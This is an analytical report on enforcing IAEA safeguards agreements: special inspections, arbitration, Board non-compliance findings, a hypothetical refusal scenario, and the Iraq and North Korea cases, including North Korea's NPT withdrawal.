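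| Special inspection | Additional places or information | As promptly as possible after consultation | Arguable at first; much clearer once the Board or a tribunal backs the request |
| Visit to check design information | New or altered facilities | A week | Inconsistent with the Subsidiary Arrangements; lawyers disagree about the agreement itself |
| Complementary access | Nuclear sites, other declared places, places the Agency picks for sampling | 24 hours; two hours or less during a visit to the site | Breach if a protocol is in force, though at some places a substitute will do; otherwise no breach |

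### Arbitration, and demands that cannot wait for it

If the state says that the Agency has misread the agreement, either side can ask for consultations, and the state can ask the Board to consider the question and can take part in the discussion. If that fails, either side can insist on arbitration. Each side names one arbitrator, and those two elect a chair. If one side has not named an arbitrator after 30 days, or the two arbitrators have not elected a chair after another 30, either side can ask the President of the International Court of Justice to make the appointment. Decisions require the agreement of two of the three arbitrators and bind both sides. The template sets no deadline for the tribunal's ruling.

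A government could use arbitration to delay an inspection for a long time. Paragraph 18 limits this by letting the Board call for "essential and urgent" action without waiting for the arbitrators. The state can still argue that the Agency was wrong, but the dispute no longer gives it a reason to refuse access.

The paragraph has no penalty of its own. Carlson counts ignoring such a call as another refusal to cooperate, and the Board can take that into account when deciding whether to make a finding. The Board can also repeat the call. It made such demands of Iran in June and November 2024. In June 2025 it noted that Iran had not met them, found Iran in non-compliance and reaffirmed the demand.

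The bar on arbitration covers only findings under paragraph 19 and anything the Board does as a result of them. A state could presumably still ask a tribunal to rule, after the event, on whether an "essential and urgent" demand was justified. It might even try to contest a finding of non-compliance that the Board had made under the Statute alone, by arguing that the dispute was about how to apply the agreement. The Board therefore has a reason to make a paragraph 19 finding together with one under the Statute, as it did with Iran in 2025.

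### Why the Board does not need proof

Carlson's account of the origin of the "not able to verify" test in paragraph 19 relies on the American review of the negotiations. According to *INFCIRC 153 after 25 years* (1997), the review followed Israel's 1981 bombing of Iraq's Osirak reactor and the public argument afterward about whether safeguards would have caught misuse of the reactor in time. The US government classified the review on completion in 1984 and released it in 1996. Carlson adds that participants from other countries checked it before it was final, so it reflects more than one delegation's memory, though it is still an American document.

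According to the review, the negotiators did not expect inspectors to prove much. They included the power to act without a definitive finding because a real case was unlikely to be clear-cut. This fits the account of one participant, Ryukichi Imai of the Japan Atomic Power Company. Writing alongside Ungerer in 1971, he thought that safeguards should restrain governments from trying diversion rather than aim to catch it "red-handed". The template's definition of what inspectors are looking for also includes diversion "for purposes unknown". Carlson considers that phrase essential, because inspectors are far more likely to find signs of suspicious work than an actual weapon.

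Read literally, though, "not able to verify" would cover many innocent states. *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* points out that the Agency can't rule out secret facilities in a country that has only a comprehensive agreement. According to UNIDIR, the Agency draws the "broader conclusion" that all of a country's nuclear material is in peaceful use only where an Additional Protocol is also in force. Nobody proposes that every state without a protocol be reported to the Security Council. The test has to mean something narrower, most plausibly that the Agency has raised a specific question about a state's nuclear material and cannot get an answer. This is also the natural reading of the Board's duty to consider the "degree of assurance" that existing safeguards provide, because a gap in the evidence matters less in a country where the Agency has found no other problems.

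### Breach, failure to verify and guilt

When a state refuses access to inspectors, its critics usually say that it has broken its agreement, that nobody can now tell what it is doing with its nuclear material, and that it must have something to hide. Each of these claims needs different evidence.

The texts support treating a refusal as a breach if the state was obliged to grant access. The IAEA's safeguards glossary, as UNIDIR reproduces it, lists "obstructing the activities of IAEA inspectors" among its examples of non-compliance. A refusal is usually easy to prove, because it normally happens in the open and often in writing. The dispute is over whether the state was obliged to grant access and whether the breach is serious enough for the Security Council's attention. UNIDIR classes a denial of access as an "anomaly", like a discrepancy over a significant quantity of nuclear material.

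A breach does not always stop the Agency from verifying. If a state turns inspectors away from a reactor but admits them the following week, and the cameras and seals are intact, the Agency may have lost only time. The Agency may also be unable to verify when the state has done nothing wrong, as in Carlson's example of a major safety problem that temporarily closes a site. Paragraph 76(d) covers such cases by requiring the state and the Agency to make other arrangements promptly. The wording of paragraph 19 would still allow a report, because the test depends only on what the Agency can verify, not on who is at fault.

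No provision treats refusal as proof of diversion. If a state's declarations contain an inconsistency, the Additional Protocol forbids the Agency to draw any conclusion until the state has had an opportunity to clarify it. Governments can have innocent reasons for refusing access, such as protecting trade or military secrets, and both the template and the protocol have clauses to protect confidential information. Refusal is still some evidence of diversion when a state has been offered managed access and could clear its name by accepting, since it must have some reason to prefer remaining under suspicion. Carlson thinks it reasonable to assume that such a state may be concealing diversion, but his legal argument does not depend on that assumption. Because the refusal itself will usually prevent the Agency from finding out, he considers it enough that the state has frustrated the agreement.

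The standard of proof therefore depends on the finding. For a finding of diversion, Carlson applies the balance of probabilities, the usual standard in international fact-finding. The Board cannot conclude that material went into weapons just because it doesn't know what the material was for. The template sets no standard for a finding under paragraph 19, which concerns the Agency's own inability to verify, and the Agency is the best source of evidence on that. This creates a risk for the inspected state, because inspectors could in principle ask for too much, be refused, and then report that they were unable to verify.

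The state's protection against this is its right to "every reasonable opportunity" to reassure the Board. It can send a representative, supply documents or offer a visit, and a Board that refused to listen would itself be breaking the agreement. According to the American review, a state that fails to take the opportunity gives the Board an additional ground for action. The opportunities need only be "reasonable", so they must run out at some point, but the template leaves the Board to decide when. In its 2025 resolution on Iran, the Board cited "numerous opportunities" going back to 2019.

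That resolution also addresses the failures to cooperate and the inability to verify in separate, consecutive paragraphs, and it contains no finding of diversion.

### How a refusal would play out

Ruritania is an imaginary country with a comprehensive safeguards agreement, one research reactor and no Additional Protocol. Satellite pictures show a large new building a few kilometres from the reactor, and a foreign supplier admits selling Ruritania equipment for separating plutonium. When the Secretariat asks what the building is for, Ruritania answers that it is an army depot.

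The Director General considers the answer inadequate and asks for a special inspection under paragraph 73. He could have asked a month earlier or a year later, because the template does not limit how long the Agency may exchange letters first. Ruritania must consult "forthwith", so its delegation comes to Vienna, where it objects that the depot is a military secret. Paragraphs 73 and 77 contain no exception for military sites, but access still requires Ruritania's agreement, which the delegation withholds. No provision limits how long the consultation may last.

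Ruritania might invoke paragraph 76(d), arguing that an explosion has made the site unsafe (a country at war could argue something similar). It would then have to agree on a substitute arrangement with the Agency, which the Director General would report to the Board. Carlson knew of no case up to 2022 in which anyone had invoked the paragraph. Ruritania asks for arbitration instead. If neither side hurries, 60 days pass before either can ask the President of the International Court of Justice to appoint a chair, and the tribunal then has no deadline for its decision.

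The Board can act immediately. The Director General reports to it, and it decides by simple majority under paragraph 18 that access to the depot is essential and urgent. The Board may set a deadline in its demand, but the template does not require one. Ruritania ignores the demand, and its refusal is now very difficult to defend as anything but a breach. The Board can then find Ruritania in non-compliance under the Statute, also by simple majority and with no deadline for doing so.

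A majority also wants a finding under paragraph 19, which arbitrators could not review. The governors first have to weigh the assurance they already have. Inspectors have accounted for all the fuel at the reactor, which counts in Ruritania's favour but gives no assurance about the depot. The governors also have to hear Ruritania, which offers photographs, then a tour of the perimeter, then a proper visit next spring. Each offer gives friendly governors a reason to postpone the vote, and the Board must judge how many offers are enough. Between the first letter and the final vote, the template specifies only two periods in days, both for appointing arbitrators.

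When the Board votes, it can report that Ruritania has refused access and that the Agency cannot verify what has happened to the country's nuclear material. Under Carlson's standard, the Board would need evidence that made diversion more likely than not before it could find that Ruritania had diverted any material. The equipment purchase and the failure to explain it would count towards that finding, but the locked depot would not be enough by itself.

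## What happened when Iraq was found to have hidden a programme?

Iraq accepted comprehensive safeguards in 1972, and through the 1980s IAEA inspectors regularly checked the fuel at its research reactors at Tuwaitha, near Baghdad. They found no sign of diversion. During the same years Iraqi engineers were secretly working on uranium enrichment, mainly with calutrons, machines that use large magnets to separate uranium-235 from the heavier isotope. Some of this work took place at Tuwaitha, in buildings that routine inspections did not cover.

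Iraq's hidden programme was discovered as a result of a war over Kuwait, which Iraq invaded in August 1990. A coalition led by the United States drove Iraq out early in 1991, and the Security Council made weapons inspections a term of the ceasefire. Within three months, IAEA teams had evidence of the enrichment work. Late that year, a speaker at the United Nations asked how such a large programme had escaped the Agency's regular inspections. They had missed it largely because they checked what Iraq had declared, a gap that states later negotiated the Additional Protocol to narrow.

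### The Board's finding and the Council's response

When Hans Blix, then Director General, reported the discoveries to the Security Council, he listed the evidence without judging whether Iraq had complied with its safeguards agreement. He told the Board, however, that Iraq had not complied, in particular because it had not put all its nuclear material under safeguards. The Board held a special meeting on 18 July 1991 and found Iraq in non-compliance by 31 votes to one, with Cuba, Nigeria and Tunisia abstaining.

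IAEA's *Iraq's Non-Compliance with Its Safeguards Obligations* (1991), a draft submitted by the Security Council's five permanent members, required Iraq to place all its undeclared material under safeguards, "regardless of quantity or location", and to stop obstructing inspectors. The Board reported Iraq to the Security Council, citing Article XII.C. If Iraq failed to correct the breach, the Board could then consider the Agency's own penalties. These probably worried Iraq little, because it was already under a trade embargo.

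France's governor later listed what Iraq had hidden: about 100 tons of natural uranium as dioxide, 2.5 tons as tetrachloride, and about 500 grams of uranium hexafluoride enriched to an average of 4%. The enriched material contained at most 20 grams of uranium-235, far below the 75 kilograms the Agency counts as a significant quantity at such low enrichment. Iraq's offence was therefore concealment and the plant it was building. Carlson cites the case as evidence against the narrow description of diversion in the Agency's 2001 glossary.

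Inspectors soon found plutonium too. According to the IAEA record of the Board's next debate, on 12 September, Iraq had irradiated 46 fuel pins in a safeguarded facility and produced three grams of plutonium. Iraq said the amount was insignificant and the work experimental. Germany's governor replied that the Agency might have exempted three grams if Iraq had reported them. Iraq had also argued in writing that the Agency knew the reactor's specifications and should have asked the staff to record the irradiation. Germany's governor thought a country wishing to comply would have recorded it without being asked. The Board did not vote this time, but its chairman noted "further non-compliance" over Iraq's objection and had Blix report that as well.

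The UN Security Council had already responded on 15 August. *Security Council resolution 707 (1991)* condemned Iraq for violating both the ceasefire terms and the safeguards agreement, and demanded full disclosure of its weapons programmes and "immediate, unconditional and unrestricted access" to any site. It also called Iraq's conduct a material breach of the ceasefire resolution, a label that became important in 2003.

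The Soviet governor told the Board that its July finding was the basis for the Council's conclusion that Iraq had broken the Non-Proliferation Treaty. The finding mattered legally, but it didn't bring the Council into the case, because the Council had ordered inspections in April, three months earlier. This reversed the order set out in Article XII.C, so we can't use Iraq's case to judge whether a report from the Board leads the Council to act.

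### Where the inspectors' rights came from

The UN Security Council set the ceasefire terms in *Resolution 687 (1991)*, adopted on 3 April 1991 under Chapter VII of the UN Charter. Iraq had to declare its nuclear material and weapons facilities within 15 days, accept urgent on-site inspections, and let inspectors remove or destroy whatever it was not allowed to keep. The Council created a new body, the UN Special Commission (UNSCOM), for chemical and biological weapons and long-range missiles. It gave the nuclear work to the IAEA's Director General, but UNSCOM could designate sites for inspection that Iraq had not declared.

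The safeguards agreement let Iraq withhold its consent when the Agency asked for a special inspection, but under Resolution 687 Iraq gave its consent once, in advance. Iraq's National Assembly accepted the resolution's terms on 6 April, and United Nations records show that the Council then declared the formal ceasefire in effect. If Iraq refused an inspection after that, it would be breaking the terms of the ceasefire.

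The Council gave the job to Blix personally rather than to the Agency because the United States feared that Iraq and its friends on the Board would interfere. Blix set up an Action Team that sat outside the safeguards department and reported directly to him. In a note to the 1991 General Conference, the IAEA also treated its tasks for the Council separately from the breach of the safeguards agreement.

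Trade sanctions and the threat of renewed bombing backed these rights. The Council had embargoed Iraq's trade since August 1990, and under Resolution 687 the ban on Iraqi exports would end only when the Council agreed that Iraq had completed its disarmament. In November 1990, in Resolution 678, the Council had also authorised states to use "all necessary means" to free Kuwait and restore peace in the region, and American and British aircraft stayed nearby after the ceasefire.

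### Refusals, threats and openings

Iraq began refusing access almost at once. In June 1991 it kept an IAEA team out of a military site at Abu Ghraib for several days, and let them in only after it had taken equipment away. A delegate complained at the United Nations that the inspectors had even had to make way for heavy machinery entering the site. Days later, at Fallujah, inspectors photographed trucks carrying calutron parts, and Iraqi guards fired warning shots over their heads. The Council sent Blix and other senior officials to Baghdad, and on 7 July Iraq admitted that it had an enrichment programme.

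In the September debate, Iraq's governor told the Board that nobody could claim Iraq was denying access to its sites. Six days earlier, Iraq had blocked the first inspection team that planned to use helicopters, according to the chronology in the United Nations' *UNSCOM*. President George H. W. Bush threatened to send warplanes to escort the helicopters, and Iraq agreed to the flights on 24 September.

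That same week, inspectors in Baghdad found a large collection of papers on Iraq's efforts to acquire nuclear weapons. Iraqi officials confiscated some of them. When the inspectors refused to give up a second set, Iraq kept the team in a car park for four days. Iraq released the inspectors with the documents after the Council threatened enforcement action.

The pattern continued through the decade, with weaker and weaker results. In July 1992 Iraq kept UNSCOM out of the Agriculture Ministry for about three weeks. After more threats it admitted a team with no members from the countries that had fought it. The team found nothing, but Iraq had had three weeks to remove any evidence. In January 1993 Iraq barred UNSCOM's aircraft. The United States, Britain and France bombed Iraqi air defences, the United States fired cruise missiles at a factory near Baghdad, and Iraq let the flights resume.

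Iraq kept withholding information about its nuclear programme even after inspectors got into its buildings. The IAEA learned how much Iraq had held back only in August 1995, when Saddam Hussein's son-in-law, who had run the weapons programmes, defected to Jordan. Iraq then handed over a large number of documents and admitted that, after invading Kuwait, it had begun a crash programme to make a bomb from its safeguarded reactor fuel. The General Assembly voted 144 to one, with North Korea against, to express deep concern that Iraq had withheld information since 1991 (United Nations, 1995). A year later the Assembly noted a more constructive approach but still complained that Iraq had failed to give immediate access (United Nations, 1996).

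In 1997 the Council tried a smaller penalty. *Iraq-Kuwait*, the Congressional Research Service's collection of Council resolutions, includes two from that year condemning Iraq's repeated refusals of access. In the later one, Resolution 1134, the Council said it intended to restrict Iraqi officials' travel if the refusals continued. Iraq responded by expelling the American inspectors, the Council imposed the travel ban, and Russia brokered the inspectors' return within weeks. Early in 1998 UN Secretary-General Kofi Annan settled a dispute over Saddam's palaces by agreeing that diplomats would accompany the inspectors.

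That deal lasted until August, when Iraq stopped cooperating. It backed down in November with American bombers already in the air, but UNSCOM soon reported fresh obstruction. In December the inspectors left, and the United States and Britain bombed Iraq for four days. Force had helped inspectors gain access in 1993, but after the 1998 bombing Iraq kept them out for almost four years.

### Resolution 1441

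After the attacks of 11 September 2001 the United States threatened to overthrow Saddam's government, and in September 2002 Iraq agreed to readmit inspectors. On 8 November the Council unanimously adopted Resolution 1441, which decided that Iraq "has been and remains in material breach" of its obligations and offered it a final opportunity to comply. Iraq had 30 days to give a complete account of its weapons programmes. False statements or omissions in that account, and any failure to cooperate fully, would be a "further material breach".

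The Council had thus decided in advance how to classify a refusal, but not how it would respond. Inspectors were to report any interference immediately, and the Council would then meet "to consider the situation". The Council also recalled its warnings that Iraq would face "serious consequences".

This made it hard for the inspectors to define obstruction. Blix, who by then led UNSCOM's successor, UNMOVIC, recalled a television interviewer asking him what would count. He said one flat tyre on an Iraqi escort's car was an accident, but two or three on the same trip might be serious. Asked where he drew the line, he answered, "Somewhere between one and two." He admitted the reply was flippant, but he couldn't tell the Iraqis how much obstruction they could get away with.

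Inspections resumed on 27 November 2002, and Iraq submitted about 12,000 pages the following month. In January Blix told the Council that Iraq was generally giving prompt access but did not seem to have genuinely accepted disarmament. On 7 March 2003 he reported more active cooperation and the destruction of banned missiles, and estimated that the remaining disarmament tasks would take months. Mohamed ElBaradei, by then head of the IAEA, said that three months of inspections had produced no evidence that Iraq had revived its nuclear weapons programme. Neither he nor Blix ever reported a material breach.

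Britain's attorney general, Peter Goldsmith, gave the fullest public argument that a government could decide for itself that Iraq had committed a material breach of the ceasefire terms, and attack. He reasoned that Resolution 678 had authorised force and that the ceasefire had suspended that authority without ending it, so a material breach revived it. The Security Council had already declared Iraq in breach in Resolution 1441, and he argued that it had promised only to discuss any further failure. If its members had meant to require another decision before anyone used force, he reasoned, they could have written that.

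There was some precedent for this. In January 1993 the UN Secretary-General, Boutros Boutros-Ghali, had said that Resolution 678 gave the states bombing Iraq a mandate.

France, Russia and China had declared when they voted for Resolution 1441 that it excluded any automatic use of force. The American ambassador had also said that it contained no "hidden triggers". The three countries argued that the Council had set the terms of the ceasefire, so the Council had to decide whether a breach ended it. In their view, Resolution 678 was about Kuwait, which had been free for twelve years, and in Resolution 687 the Council had kept for itself any further steps needed to carry out the terms.

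This second reading seems better, because inspectors would seem to have little reason to report a breach to the Council "for assessment" if any member could make the assessment on its own. But Goldsmith had a point about the drafting. The negotiators wrote "consider" where they could have written "decide", and the vagueness helped them get all fifteen votes.

The United States, Britain and Spain proposed another resolution that would have given Iraq a deadline of 17 March. France promised to veto it, and the sponsors withdrew it when they could not get it passed. The invasion began on 20 March without explicit authorisation from the Council. American investigators later found no stockpiles of banned weapons and concluded that Iraq had ended its nuclear weapons programme in 1991.

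### What the threats bought

This history gives considerable support to the case for strong inspection mandates. Years of routine visits had missed the enrichment programme, and inspectors with wider powers exposed it within months. Australia's governor told the Board in September 1991 that the Agency could deal with undeclared activity "given the appropriate tools". In that month's two confrontations, over the helicopters and the documents, Iraq gave way after threats of force. It also readmitted inspectors in 2002 after such threats. Iraq seems very unlikely to have done any of this just to honour its safeguards agreement.

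Canada's governor raised the main objection in the same debate. He said the Council had agreed on Iraq because Iraq had been the aggressor in the Gulf war, and that its defeat had given the inspectors an authority that "might not prevail in any future violation". He was right that these conditions were unusual. A government that has not recently lost a war has little reason to give up its right to refuse inspectors access, and the Council is unlikely to impose such terms on a permanent member's ally.

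A less obvious weakness was that Iraq could not rely on compliance to end the pressure. By 1997 the IAEA had a coherent picture of the old nuclear programme, and Blix suggested informally to Council members that they could declare the nuclear part of the disarmament complete. The United States resisted because it feared helping those who wanted to lift sanctions. The sanctions would probably have stayed anyway, since UNSCOM's chemical, biological and missile files were still open, but a government has less reason to give inspectors access if it expects no reward for it.

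In 2003 the threat of force failed in a different way. It had gained inspectors access, and they were finding evidence that Iraq had no nuclear weapons programme when the governments making the threat invaded. The Security Council did not end the inspectors' mandate until June 2007, and even then it did not declare Iraq back in compliance.

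## What happened when North Korea refused a special inspection?

North Korea joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty in December 1985, but its safeguards agreement came into force only on 10 April 1992. A month later, North Korea gave the IAEA its first declaration of nuclear material. Most of its facilities were at Yongbyon, a research centre north of the capital. One was a nearly finished building that North Korea called the Radiochemical Laboratory. It was a reprocessing plant, where chemists dissolve used reactor fuel and separate the plutonium from the waste. North Korea said it had reprocessed fuel there once, in 1990, obtaining a small quantity of plutonium from damaged fuel rods from its small experimental reactor.

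Inspectors took samples of the plutonium and the waste. Uranium fuel in a reactor produces several isotopes of plutonium, and their proportions depend on how the operators run the reactor. Reprocessing doesn't change these proportions, so the traces of plutonium left in the waste should match the separated plutonium. Chemists can also estimate when someone separated it, because one of the isotopes decays into americium at a known rate.

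By July 1992, the IAEA's results did not fit North Korea's declaration. In a Security Council briefing published by the IAEA (1993), Hans Blix, then Director General, compared the declared plutonium and the declared waste to "two gloves which don't match". The waste indicated that North Korea had more plutonium than it had declared, and the plutonium indicated that there was waste it had not shown. The Agency suspected that North Korea had reprocessed fuel several times. Blix could not say whether the undeclared plutonium amounted to grams or kilograms.

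The waste could help settle that. Blix told the Council that a few kilograms of plutonium take up no more space than a fist, but separating each kilogram leaves about 200 cubic metres of waste. Separating the 8 kilograms the Agency counts as significant would leave about 1,600 cubic metres, which is much harder to hide than the plutonium.

The Agency wanted to inspect two sites. Its officials had visited the first, a building near the reprocessing plant, in September 1992. The North Koreans told them it had one storey, and they saw some military equipment inside. Satellite pictures taken during construction later showed a lower floor, which had since been hidden by landscaping. At the second site, pictures from that autumn showed earth covering what looked like a nuclear waste store. Someone had removed the road to it and planted trees and shrubs. Blix said the layout was very similar to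 that of a waste site the inspectors knew at Tuwaitha in Iraq.

### From the request to the finding

Blix first tried to arrange a visit without invoking the safeguards agreement. North Korea's atomic energy minister had earlier invited Agency officials to see sites whether or not they were in the declaration, and Blix thought North Korea would accept an informal visit more easily than a special inspection. Weeks of meetings and cables did not lead to a visit.

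North Korea said it refused because the sites were military and the Agency had learned about them from a third party, according to the IAEA's *Report by the Director General of the International Atomic Energy Agency* (1993). Blix replied that he had no interest in non-nuclear military matters, but that calling a site military could not exempt it from inspection if the Agency had reason to think it relevant.

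The complaint about the source is easier to sympathize with. The pictures came from the United States, with which North Korea had never made peace after the Korean War, and a government in that position will suspect that inspectors are choosing targets for its enemy. But the Agency's doubts had begun with its own samples, and its power to request a special inspection depends on whether the state's information is adequate, not on who supplied the other evidence.

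On 9 February 1993, Blix formally requested a special inspection. He wanted historical records, an explanation of the listed inconsistencies, and access to both sites to take samples. The Agency had never before asked for a special inspection of an undeclared site. The minister came to Vienna with experts for two days of talks, which settled nothing.

The Secretariat showed the Board the satellite pictures in a closed session. On 25 February, the Board decided without a vote that access was "essential and urgent" and told Blix to report back within a month.

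North Korea answered on 10 March that it could not yet consider receiving a team. It cited the annual Team Spirit military exercise by American and South Korean forces, and a "state of semi-war" it had declared the day before. On 12 March it announced its withdrawal from the Non-Proliferation Treaty. It said its position would not change until the United States stopped its "nuclear threats" and the IAEA Secretariat returned to impartiality.

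Blix told North Korea that it still had to admit inspectors, because withdrawal takes effect only after three months' notice. The Board confirmed this on 18 March, again without a vote. The next day Blix warned that he would have to report non-compliance if he had no access by 31 March. He also offered to discuss ways to protect military secrets, provided that inspectors could still take samples. On 30 March the minister replied that he was ready to consult about the agreement but would not discuss special inspections.

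Blix reported North Korea's non-compliance, using that word himself. He cited the general duty to cooperate and the articles on special inspections and on urgent demands by the Board. North Korea had also blocked ordinary ad hoc inspections, so it was breaking the agreement even if it was entitled to dispute access to the two sites.

On 1 April 1993, 51 days after Blix's request, the Board found North Korea in non-compliance. It also found that the Agency could not verify that there had been no diversion, but it did not find that North Korea had diverted anything. This time the governors voted, with 28 in favour, two (China and Libya) against and four abstaining.

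In the resolution, the Board said it was reporting North Korea to the Security Council "as required by Article XII.C of the Statute". The governors evidently thought in 1993 that they had no choice, or were content to say so. Ten years later, the Secretariat's lawyers concluded that reporting is discretionary.

### What the Security Council did with the report

That April, Blix told the Council that the safeguards system needed the Council's backing wherever a state resisted the Agency's rights. The Council responded on 11 May by adopting Resolution 825, with 13 votes in favour, none against, and China and Pakistan abstaining (UN Security Council, 1993).

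In the resolution, the Council called on North Korea to reconsider its withdrawal and to comply with its safeguards agreement as the Board had specified in February. The Council also asked Blix to keep consulting and said it would consider further action if necessary. The resolution did not invoke Chapter VII, set a deadline or impose any penalty. China wanted the matter settled through talks and could have vetoed sanctions, so a stronger text would probably have failed.

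The Council had at least acted before the notice period ran out. American and North Korean diplomats then met in New York, and North Korea suspended its withdrawal on 11 June, one day before it would have taken effect, according to WISE, an anti-nuclear information service. The Council's resolution may deserve some of the credit, but North Korea had also gained direct talks with the United States, which it badly wanted.

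North Korea did not admit inspectors to the two sites. It now claimed a special status, partly in and partly out of the treaty, and decided for itself which inspections to allow. In a September 1993 letter to Blix, which the United Nations circulated, the minister wrote that the Agency must not "unilaterally insist on our acceptance of inspection only". He called the nuclear issue political.

### How the Agreed Framework postponed the inspection

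In May 1994 North Korea began unloading the fuel from its experimental reactor. Measurements of selected rods could also have shown whether this was the reactor's first load or whether an earlier load had been sent for reprocessing. North Korea did not let inspectors set those rods aside, and it mixed up the fuel as it removed it. Blix told the Security Council that the Agency could no longer use the fuel to check this.

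On 10 June the Board cut off all technical assistance to North Korea except medical aid. Three days later North Korea left the IAEA. The safeguards agreement stayed in force, but the Board had no leverage left.

The United States was meanwhile seeking sanctions and making plans to bomb Yongbyon, and North Korea said it would treat sanctions as an act of war. Former president Jimmy Carter flew to Pyongyang in June and restarted the talks. The talks led to the Agreed Framework, which the two governments signed in Geneva on 21 October 1994.

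North Korea agreed to freeze and eventually dismantle its experimental reactor, two larger reactors it was building and the reprocessing plant. It also agreed to store its used fuel rods, of which there were about 8,000, and to remain in the Non-Proliferation Treaty. In return, the United States would organise the construction of two modern power reactors less suited to making bombs, by a target date of 2003. Until the first was finished, North Korea would receive 500,000 tons of heavy fuel oil a year. At the Security Council's request, IAEA inspectors stayed at Yongbyon to monitor the freeze.

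The disputed inspection was postponed until a "significant portion" of the reactor project was complete. North Korea promised that it would then take whatever steps the Agency considered necessary to check its first declaration, before the key nuclear components arrived. The delay protected both sides. North Korea could keep its secret as leverage until it saw the reactors being built, and the United States could withhold the essential parts until inspectors had done their work.

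American negotiators accepted this because they cared more about the plutonium North Korea could make in the future than about what it had already made. The hidden plutonium might have been enough for one or two bombs, while the larger reactors would eventually have produced enough for dozens. The plutonium freeze held for eight years and work on the larger reactors never recovered, which was more than any IAEA finding or Council resolution achieved.

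But the deal also rewarded the refusal. A state that had kept inspectors out of two sites was now due to receive two power stations, and a duty that the Board had called urgent was now tied to the schedule for building them. Waiting also weakened the evidence. In a letter to the Security Council, Blix (1996) reported no progress on preserving the information needed to check the declaration. An inspection that takes place years late may find little if the inspected state has controlled the evidence in the meantime. The deal was probably still worth it in 1994, given that the alternatives were sanctions China would not support and a war. However, it is a poor model for a treaty, because other governments could see that North Korea had gained from refusing.

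### The collapse, and a second report

The reactor project ran years behind schedule, and workers poured the first concrete only in August 2002. In October American officials told North Korea that they knew it was secretly working on uranium enrichment, a second route to a bomb that the freeze at Yongbyon did not cover. They said the North Koreans admitted it, which North Korea later denied. The United States and its partners stopped the fuel oil shipments, and in December North Korea announced that it was ending the freeze.

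North Korea then cut the Agency's seals and disabled its cameras. The IAEA's *Implementation of Safeguards in the Democratic People's Republic of Korea* (2002) reported this to the Board on 30 December. The inspectors left the next day on North Korea's orders. On 10 January 2003, North Korea announced that it was leaving the Non-Proliferation Treaty with immediate effect.

The Board had offered North Korea another chance a few days earlier. On 12 February the Board found the country in further non-compliance and again reported it to the Security Council. The Acronym Institute's *IAEA Resolution on North Korea, February 12* (2003) gives the vote as 31 to none, with Cuba and Russia abstaining. China, which had voted against the finding ten years earlier, did not oppose this one.

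The Council discussed the report on 9 April but could not agree even on a statement. China thought pressure would do harm, and from August it hosted talks among six governments, which gave the Council a reason to wait. North Korea said in 2003 that it had reprocessed the stored fuel rods, and in February 2005 that it had nuclear weapons. The Council adopted no resolution on North Korea until July 2006, when it responded to missile launches. On 9 October 2006 North Korea exploded its first nuclear device. Five days later the Council imposed sanctions under Chapter VII in Resolution 1718, three years and eight months after the Board's second report.

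The size of the Board's majority seems to have made no difference to the Council's response. The Council did less in 2003, when no Board member opposed the finding, than in 1993, when some members did. North Korea had also shown that it would negotiate over its plutonium while the material was still in storage. By the time the Council imposed sanctions, it had to persuade North Korea to give up bombs, a much larger demand than an inspection of two waste sites.

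### Can a state escape a finding by leaving?

A state that withdraws under Article X of the Non-Proliferation Treaty must notify all the other parties and the Security Council, and describe the extraordinary events that it thinks justify leaving. Nobody has to approve the withdrawal, and the article does not say that a state must be complying with the treaty before it can leave.

In January 2003, North Korea claimed to have left the NPT overnight, arguing that it had used all but one day of the three-month notice period in 1993 and so needed only one more. This claim looks very weak. The treaty has no provision for pausing a notice, and for ten years the other parties could reasonably believe that the 1993 notice was no longer in effect. If any state could pause its notice a day before it expired and resume it at will, the notice period would not protect the other parties.

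It is less clear whether North Korea left the treaty on 10 April 2003, three months after its second announcement, and some governments say it did not. In 1993 the United States, Britain and Russia, which keep the treaty's official records, had already questioned whether North Korea's reasons were extraordinary events related to the treaty's subject. Complaints about a military exercise and biased inspectors are weak grounds for leaving. Good faith arguably also bars a state from withdrawing to escape the consequences of a breach. But the withdrawal article lets the withdrawing state judge whether its reasons qualify, and provides no way to overrule it. On the text alone, the withdrawal probably took effect in April, though the drafters are unlikely to have wanted that result.

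Governments have avoided deciding whether North Korea is still a member of the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT). At a meeting of treaty members in 2003, the chairman kept North Korea's nameplate himself so that delegates would not have to argue over whether to display it. UN Security Council Resolution 1718 demanded that North Korea retract its "announcement" of withdrawal, which avoids accepting that the withdrawal took effect. The annual conference of IAEA members still passes resolutions titled *Implementation of the NPT safeguards agreement* (IAEA, 2024), as if the agreement were in force. Japan's *Statement by Ambassador KAIFU Atsushi at the IAEA Board of Governors Meeting* (2025) urged North Korea to comply fully with the treaty and with comprehensive safeguards. North Korea replies that it left the IAEA in 1994 and that the agency has "neither qualifications nor justification"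 to comment, according to the Indian newspaper DT Next.

North Korea still has several duties even if the withdrawal was valid. Under the general law of treaties, a state that leaves a treaty remains responsible for breaches it committed while it was a party. North Korea refused the special inspection in 1993 and removed the seals in December 2002, so both acts came before it left, however its withdrawal is dated. Article 23 of its safeguards agreement suspended older safeguards agreements only while the newer agreement was in force. If that agreement has lapsed, a 1977 agreement covering a research reactor supplied by the Soviet Union should apply again.

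The strongest of these duties comes from the Security Council. Resolution 1718 requires North Korea to abandon its nuclear weapons and to act in accordance with its old safeguards agreement. As a member of the United Nations, North Korea must comply, whatever its status under the Non-Proliferation Treaty. The Council could have imposed this duty in 2003, or during the notice period in 1993, when a binding order to admit inspectors would have stayed in force even if North Korea had withdrawn. Later proposals to penalise withdrawal were partly a response to the Council's failure to act.

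North Korea's withdrawals have often followed attempts to make it comply. In 1993 it gave notice that it would leave the treaty about two weeks after the Board's urgent demand, and it later left the Agency three days after losing its assistance. ElBaradei's worry that a harsh finding might drive Iran out of the treaty was therefore reasonable. But the timing doesn't show that the Board caused North Korea to leave. A government that had already decided to build a bomb would also have wanted a grievance to justify leaving. North Korea was also pursuing enrichment while still receiving fuel oil under the Agreed Framework.

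### The Agency's access now

Inspectors returned to Yongbyon in July 2007 to monitor another shutdown, under a deal reached in the six-government talks. The IAEA's *Application of Safeguards in the Democratic People's Republic of Korea (DPRK)* (2007) states that the Agency had until then been unable to draw any conclusions about North Korea's nuclear activities since the end of 2002. The new monitoring covered only the facilities in the deal and did not restore full safeguards. In April 2009, after the UN Security Council condemned a rocket launch, North Korea expelled the inspectors again.

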